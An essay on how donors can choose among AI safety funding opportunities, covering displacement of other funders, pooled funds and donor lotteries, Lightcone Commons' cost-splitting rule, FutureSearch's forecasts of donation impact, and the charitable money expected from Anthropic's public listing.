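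Mowshowitz warns donors against considering only what their next dollar will do, because organizations will adapt their budgets in response. For example, suppose two groups each run one vital program and one optional program. The first pays for the vital program out of its reserves and asks donors to fund the optional one. The second spends its reserves on the optional program and then announces that the vital one will close without donations. A donor who considers only the next dollar will choose the second group, and other groups will learn to budget as the second group did.

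Mowshowitz recommends giving partly as a reward for past work, and not making trusted groups prove their cost-effectiveness again every year. This favors organizations with a track record, but a donor who follows it will sometimes fund a group's next project when the alternatives are better. One small donor can't do much to change how organizations plan, so the advice makes most sense for large funders, or for donors who think many others will reason as they do.

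The same post contains one of the better arguments for small groups. If an opportunity is easy for everyone to judge and still has no funding, others have probably looked at it and passed. Mowshowitz therefore thinks the best places to give are those where the donor knows something other funders don't.

### Delegating the choice

Most donors don't have this knowledge. Dickens put far more work into the 28 reviews than most donors would, but still classed the Centre for the Governance of AI as mainly a technical research group, which Dickens later said looked wrong. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also pointed out that it does work aimed at policymakers. Commenters said that policy groups often can't discuss their most important work in public. A grantmaker with good contacts may know about this work, which a donor won't find on websites.

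Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* promotes its pooled fund as a way for donors to avoid investigating budgets, track records and the chance that a group will get money elsewhere. Longview also says its grantmakers can act on urgent opportunities within days. Someone must still estimate how much a grant would displace other funding, but a fund that talks to other funders can do this better than an individual donor.

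In 2021, Todd himself preferred a donor lottery. If 20 people each put in $5,000, one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole $100,000 goes. Each person still directs $5,000 on average, but only the winner has to do the research, which is worth doing for $100,000.

Donors who delegate the choice may not get a close review of each application. Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) reports that SFF's recommenders had over 200 applications to review in the latest round and a nominal 30 hours each, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer than that and still felt short of time. The same post describes many regranting organizations as bureaucratic, conservative and prone to making the same mistakes as each other.

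Others worry that grantmakers are too relaxed. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, has a sense that grantmaking may again be as freewheeling as it was in 2022, when the Future Fund gave many individuals budgets to make grants from. The fund's backer, the crypto exchange FTX, later collapsed. Young's view is only an impression, and it doesn't contradict Mowshowitz's complaint, because the two mostly describe different kinds of grantmaker.

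Who makes the choice also matters. In the small-grants round described in Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, the three named reviewers were Gavin Leech of Arb Research, Ryan Kidd of MATS, and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who has given away more than $1.5 million. All three know the field well, but Leech and Kidd also lead organizations that raise money in it. A donor also has to keep checking on a fund after choosing it. Todd named the Long-Term Future Fund as a likely choice for someone without time to investigate, but the fund has since shrunk and closed.

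### Splitting the bill

Lightcone Commons, which Lightcone Infrastructure launched in July 2026, lets donors delegate as much of the choice as they like. Each funder ranks organizations, evaluators or both, and decides how far to fund each one before moving on to the next. Money given to an evaluator follows that evaluator's own ranking. Evaluators in the first round included Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI.

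When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose Ana is giving away $3 million in a round and wants a project to have up to $100,000, while Ben is giving away $1 million and wants it to have $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so Ana pays $75,000 and Ben $25,000. Ben pays the remaining $50,000. A 5% charge adds $7,500, with 3% of the grant going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators who directed the money.

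Lightcone Commons presents this as an answer to what Manifund calls "funder chicken", where each funder wants to pay last. For-profit investors don't have this problem, because investing early in a good company gets them more equity per dollar. Under the splitting rule, Ben gains nothing by waiting for Ana, because the software calculates both shares together and updates them whenever anyone's ranking or budget changes.

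Ben could still save money by pretending not to want the project. Mowshowitz accepts that funders can game the system somewhat, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. Funders can also see how everyone's money would move before they commit their own. This helps donors worried about displacement, but it covers only funders on the platform, and Coefficient was not on the launch list.

For projects that can't wait for the next funding round, funders can give chosen grantors a budget for immediate grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 from that round goes back into the grantor's budget. This gives early funders the kind of repayment that the commenter on Manifund's post suggested.

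The platform is open to people who give away at least $100,000 a year, so donors with $5,000 will have to use an ordinary fund or a lottery. Habryka estimates that funders need two or three hours if they bring an evaluator they already trust and about ten if they have to find one, compared with 50 hours to choose organizations directly.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, and the funders have now decided its grants. Tentative pledges at launch came to about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. More than 60% of the pledged money therefore came from two people who already fund much of the field. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, both led by Caleb Parikh, another of the evaluators, planned to add about $2 million each. The platform may well change which projects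 these funders choose, but a group trying to rely less on Good Ventures would have to ask how much of its grant came from Moskovitz.

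## Would the money have come anyway?

Suppose a donor with $100,000 is choosing between an established group and a new one. The donor thinks there is a 20% chance that the gift would add to the established group's budget, so *a* = 0.2. Each dollar added there has a value of V = 1. If the gift instead replaces a large funder's money, that funder's next choice does 60% as much good per dollar, so W = 0.6. The gift is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 per dollar, or $68,000.

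Few funders are considering the new group, so its *a* is 0.8. With the same W, a gift to it is worth more than $68,000 if its V is above 0.70. So the new group can do almost 30% less good per dollar and still be the better choice.

These numbers are invented, but changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Assumption | Value per dollar, established group | V the new group has to beat |
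|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| New funders cut the new group's *a* to 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| The displaced funder leaves most of the money unspent, so W = 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| A gift to the established group unlocks an equal sum from a large funder | 1.40 | 1.60 |

Halving the new group's *a* raises the bar only from 0.70 to 0.80, because displaced money still does some good elsewhere. A donor's guess about a new group's V could easily be wrong by more than that. The implicit match makes a much bigger difference. It makes each dollar to the established group worth 1 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.4, and the new group has to do 60% more good per dollar than the established one.

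### What a donor can find out

The donor can check part of *a* in public records. Manifund's *Trace* database lists AI safety grants by funder and recipient, but it draws on public sources, so a group with no entry may still have private backers. The group can say which applications are pending, when it expects answers, and whether it limits any one funder's share of its budget. If a large funder will decide in six weeks and the group can last that long, waiting does little harm and removes much of the uncertainty.

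To estimate V, the donor can ask what the next $100,000 would pay for and what the group would do without it. Groups have a reason to exaggerate the difference the money would make, so it helps to see the budget too. With a new group, the donor mostly has to judge the people.

W is the hardest to estimate, because the donor would need to know which funder the gift displaces and what that funder does with the money it saves. But lowering W from 0.6 to 0.2 moves the bar by 0.30, three times as much as halving the new group's *a* does.

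Groups that larger funders won't see are also getting harder to find. Lightcone Commons takes in applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai, and its evaluators can recommend groups that never applied. If a small donor finds a promising proposal on one of those sites, much richer donors may be reading it too.

### Forecasting the difference a donation makes

In August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasting tools, tried to estimate how donations would affect 18 AI safety projects. All had public proposals open on July 31, on Manifund, grantmaking.ai and elsewhere. For each project, an AI forecaster estimated the chance that a named outside actor would stake something on its new work by the end of 2028, in a way that public records would show. It made separate estimates for no donation, a partial donation and the full amount requested.

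| Group | What would count | Chance at $0 | Full request | Chance at full funding | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries outside the US on its campaign statements | 39% | $1M | 70% | 3.1 |
| AI Safety Camp, a research training program | Recognized safety groups adopt two of its outputs | 16% | $50,000 | 26% | 20 |
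| Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models | Two leading labs or safety institutes document its tools in official evaluations | 21% | $1.96M | 31% | 0.5 |
| Timaeus | Two outside groups use or extend its methods | 46% | $589,000 | 49% | 0.5 |

ControlAI has the largest total gain, at 31 points, but AI Safety Camp has by far the largest gain per dollar. The camp is a small recipient but not a new one, since the money was for its twelfth edition.

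Dividing the gain by the size of the request favors small requests almost automatically. Across the 18 proposals, the largest gain was about ten times the smallest, but the largest request was 58 times the smallest. The rate also doesn't apply to larger gifts. AI Safety Camp asked for $50,000, and nothing in the exercise suggests that a second $50,000 would add another ten points. For ControlAI, the first $250,000 added 15 points and the remaining $750,000 added 16, so the first $250,000 added nearly three times as many points per dollar.

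The forecasts for a zero donation allow for other donors stepping in, so the gains already reflect some of the chance that the money would have come anyway. This makes them more useful than a forecast of whether the project will succeed. But the gains leave out W, the good that a displaced funder does elsewhere. A small gain can also have more than one explanation. Timaeus may not have needed the money, since it has large backers and was already merging into Resolution, or other researchers may be likely to use its methods whether or not it grows.

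The exercise has other limits:

- The outcomes differ in worth. A parliamentarian's signature and a lab's use of an evaluation tool are not the same achievement, and neither one proves that the work made AI safer.
- The forecaster did not contact the applicants, and it paid less attention to warning signs that barely affected the chosen outcome.
- Each project will end up with only one level of funding. Nobody can check the gain directly, even if the forecaster has an excellent record on ordinary questions.
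- The author of the results works for FutureSearch and was presenting its tool to donors.

A donor could reasonably use the forecasts to choose which proposals to read first, but they are weak grounds for preferring AI Safety Camp to Transluce.

### Money from the AI listings

All of these estimates depend on how much other money is coming, and the largest new source is Anthropic. The company listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and raised a record $81.3 billion for itself (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund. It will also match employees'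 gifts by up to three to one (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026).

AI safety will get only part of this. Nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare are also hoping for a share, and the founders can still change their minds, as Canelakes's title indicates. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan describes that figure as a modeled projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. But even a small share would be enough to change AI safety, since 1% of $40 billion is $400 million, about what Coefficient gave the field in 2025.

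Nobody seems to have published a total for what has reached AI safety groups so far, but most of the money is probably still to come. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Many can't sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027. However, Anthropic let some current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, so a few may have been giving for months.

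About two-thirds of the field's expected growth from 2025 to 2026 comes from Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, so the field should grow even without the Anthropic money. A donor who thinks gifts are becoming easier to replace can already point to those two funders, and the Anthropic money would add to theirs.

The money could also shrink before anyone gives it. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the listing price, but Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that US stock indexes hit seven-month lows the same day. Investors had once expected a valuation of about $2 trillion. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, puts the result at a little over $1.3 trillion, while Pollard gives $1.5 trillion. Investors were also uneasy about AI in general, and Tangermann points to the debt behind new data centers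 and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive had resigned the week before the listing.

Chen's list of open questions defines a crash as a drop of roughly 80% in the leading AI companies' value or revenue. If shares fell that far from the listing price, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $22 billion, or 12 times the whole field's expected funding for 2026. So a crash wouldn't necessarily end the new funding, but it could hit several funders at once and make donors more cautious.

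One commenter on Chen's list suggested that a crash might be tolerable because money for AI safety would be worth much less in that world, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. That may be right for the field as a whole, but it doesn't help a new group that hired people expecting a grant in spring. Another forum commenter recalls people leaving well-paid jobs to start AI safety groups when the FTX Future Fund appeared, then competing for the same amount of money as before once the fund was gone. A donor making a seed grant now could reduce this risk by funding the group for long enough to survive a disappointing 2027.

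### Giving before the money arrives

If much more money is coming, a donation now may do more good than the same donation later. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project at SecureBio, made this argument in December 2025. (Transformer is a news publication whose main funder is Coefficient.) Suppose other donors will give a group $1 million this year and $10 million next year. Another $100,000 would add 10% to its budget this year but only 1% next year. The group can also hire and plan this year so that it is ready to spend the larger sum well.

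This argument is strongest for small, growing groups, because they have the most to gain from a few extra months. A group that starts in December 2026 could have early results by the time most Anthropic staff can give. The argument also applies to an established group that needs to expand. It fails if the money comes much later than expected. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly at first, partly because they are busy and need time to decide.

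### Whether small gifts become replaceable

New money may have closed the gap that small donors used to fill. Large funders now openly invite new groups to apply. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for anything from computing credits to starting a new research organization. Coefficient Giving is now recruiting founders through Project Tailwind. Smaller funders are also inviting new groups. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call run with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. It asked for an application that takes under an hour and promised a final decision within eight weeks. If a new group fits one of these calls, a private donor may only be saving it a two-month wait.

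On the opposite reading, money was never the main obstacle. Somebody has to find each group, assess it and approve the grant, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says there "simply aren't enough grantmakers". A Coefficient staff member has estimated that 30 to 60 people do serious AI safety grantmaking. If 60 people handled the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, each would be responsible for about $31 million, close to Muehlhauser's estimate for a new grantmaker at Coefficient. More money could therefore make grantmakers even more likely to overlook very small groups.

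Most people who argue that a lack of staff time limits grants are trying to recruit grantmakers, and the evidence is mixed. By March 2025 Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that staff time had held back its grants. But when the team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. The team then roughly tripled in size, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. By its own account, the impact per dollar stayed about the same. This is fairly good evidence that staff time limited its grants more than the supply of good projects did, although the team was judging its own work.

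A shortage of good projects would be another argument for seed grants, since somebody has to pay for new groups to start, but it would be a poor reason to fund whichever groups are short of money. Small donors can probably help most by providing information about people large funders don't know, along with enough money to give those people a trial.

However, one essay on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes prizes for hitting technical targets and standard terms for new groups, so that funders can spend more without hiring proportionally more grantmakers. If funders widely adopted these ideas, private scouting would become less valuable.

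The two readings can cancel out in the formula. Suppose new money halves the new group's *a* to 0.4 and also lowers W from 0.6 to 0.4, because large funders have already funded their better options and have no time to find more. A gift to the established group is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 per dollar. For the new group to be the better choice, its V has to exceed 0.70, the same as at the start. Knowing that the field has more money is therefore not enough to choose between the groups, and a donor has to ask whether that money will reach the particular group.

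### Work that the new money may avoid

Transformer suspects that PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all critical of the race to build advanced AI, are unlikely to get much money from Anthropic's staff. Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies may not want to fund campaigns against them.

An established group can also find donations hard to replace. METR evaluates AI companies' models, so it refuses money from those companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. That makes other donors' money harder to replace than METR's reputation would suggest.

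The broadest claim about a remaining funding gap came from a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who argued in 2026 that research nonprofits had plenty of money while political groups were severely short of it. The writer was also setting up an advisory service for donors. The AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and the largest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000. US donors can't deduct gifts to most groups that lobby heavily, and private foundations face tight limits on funding them.

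Gifts to lobbying groups cost donors more because they aren't deductible. By the writer's calculation, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity pays about $659,000 after federal tax. For the same cost, the donor could give a lobbying group only $659,000, so the group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

The gap in lobbying spending is striking, but it doesn't show that another dollar would change a law. One commenter pointed out that the post had missed several of Coefficient's larger policy grants. Another thought the real divide was between research and advocacy, since advocacy groups that can take tax-deductible gifts were also short of money. That commenter wasn't sure this would still be true in a year.

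Not all political work is short of money. The AI company Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. The shortage is probably worst for groups whose aims conflict with those of AI companies.

Gates makes the strongest recent claim for grassroots groups, that they are arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety given how urgent and promising their work is. Gates wants donors to act within weeks because the chance to slow AI down may not last and groups need time to turn money into results. A group that is always short of cash may also learn to plan too cautiously. Gates has a background in grassroots work, though, and the groups wrote most of their own entries in the post, which had not been independently verified.

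FutureSearch's forecasts give some reason to judge these groups one by one. It forecast that full funding of $450,000 would raise the chance of ten members of Congress signing PauseAI US's public letter only from 7% to 15%, while ControlAI had the largest forecast gain of all 18 proposals. But earlier in 2026 ControlAI was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, so a donor with $5,000 would have had to give to another group.
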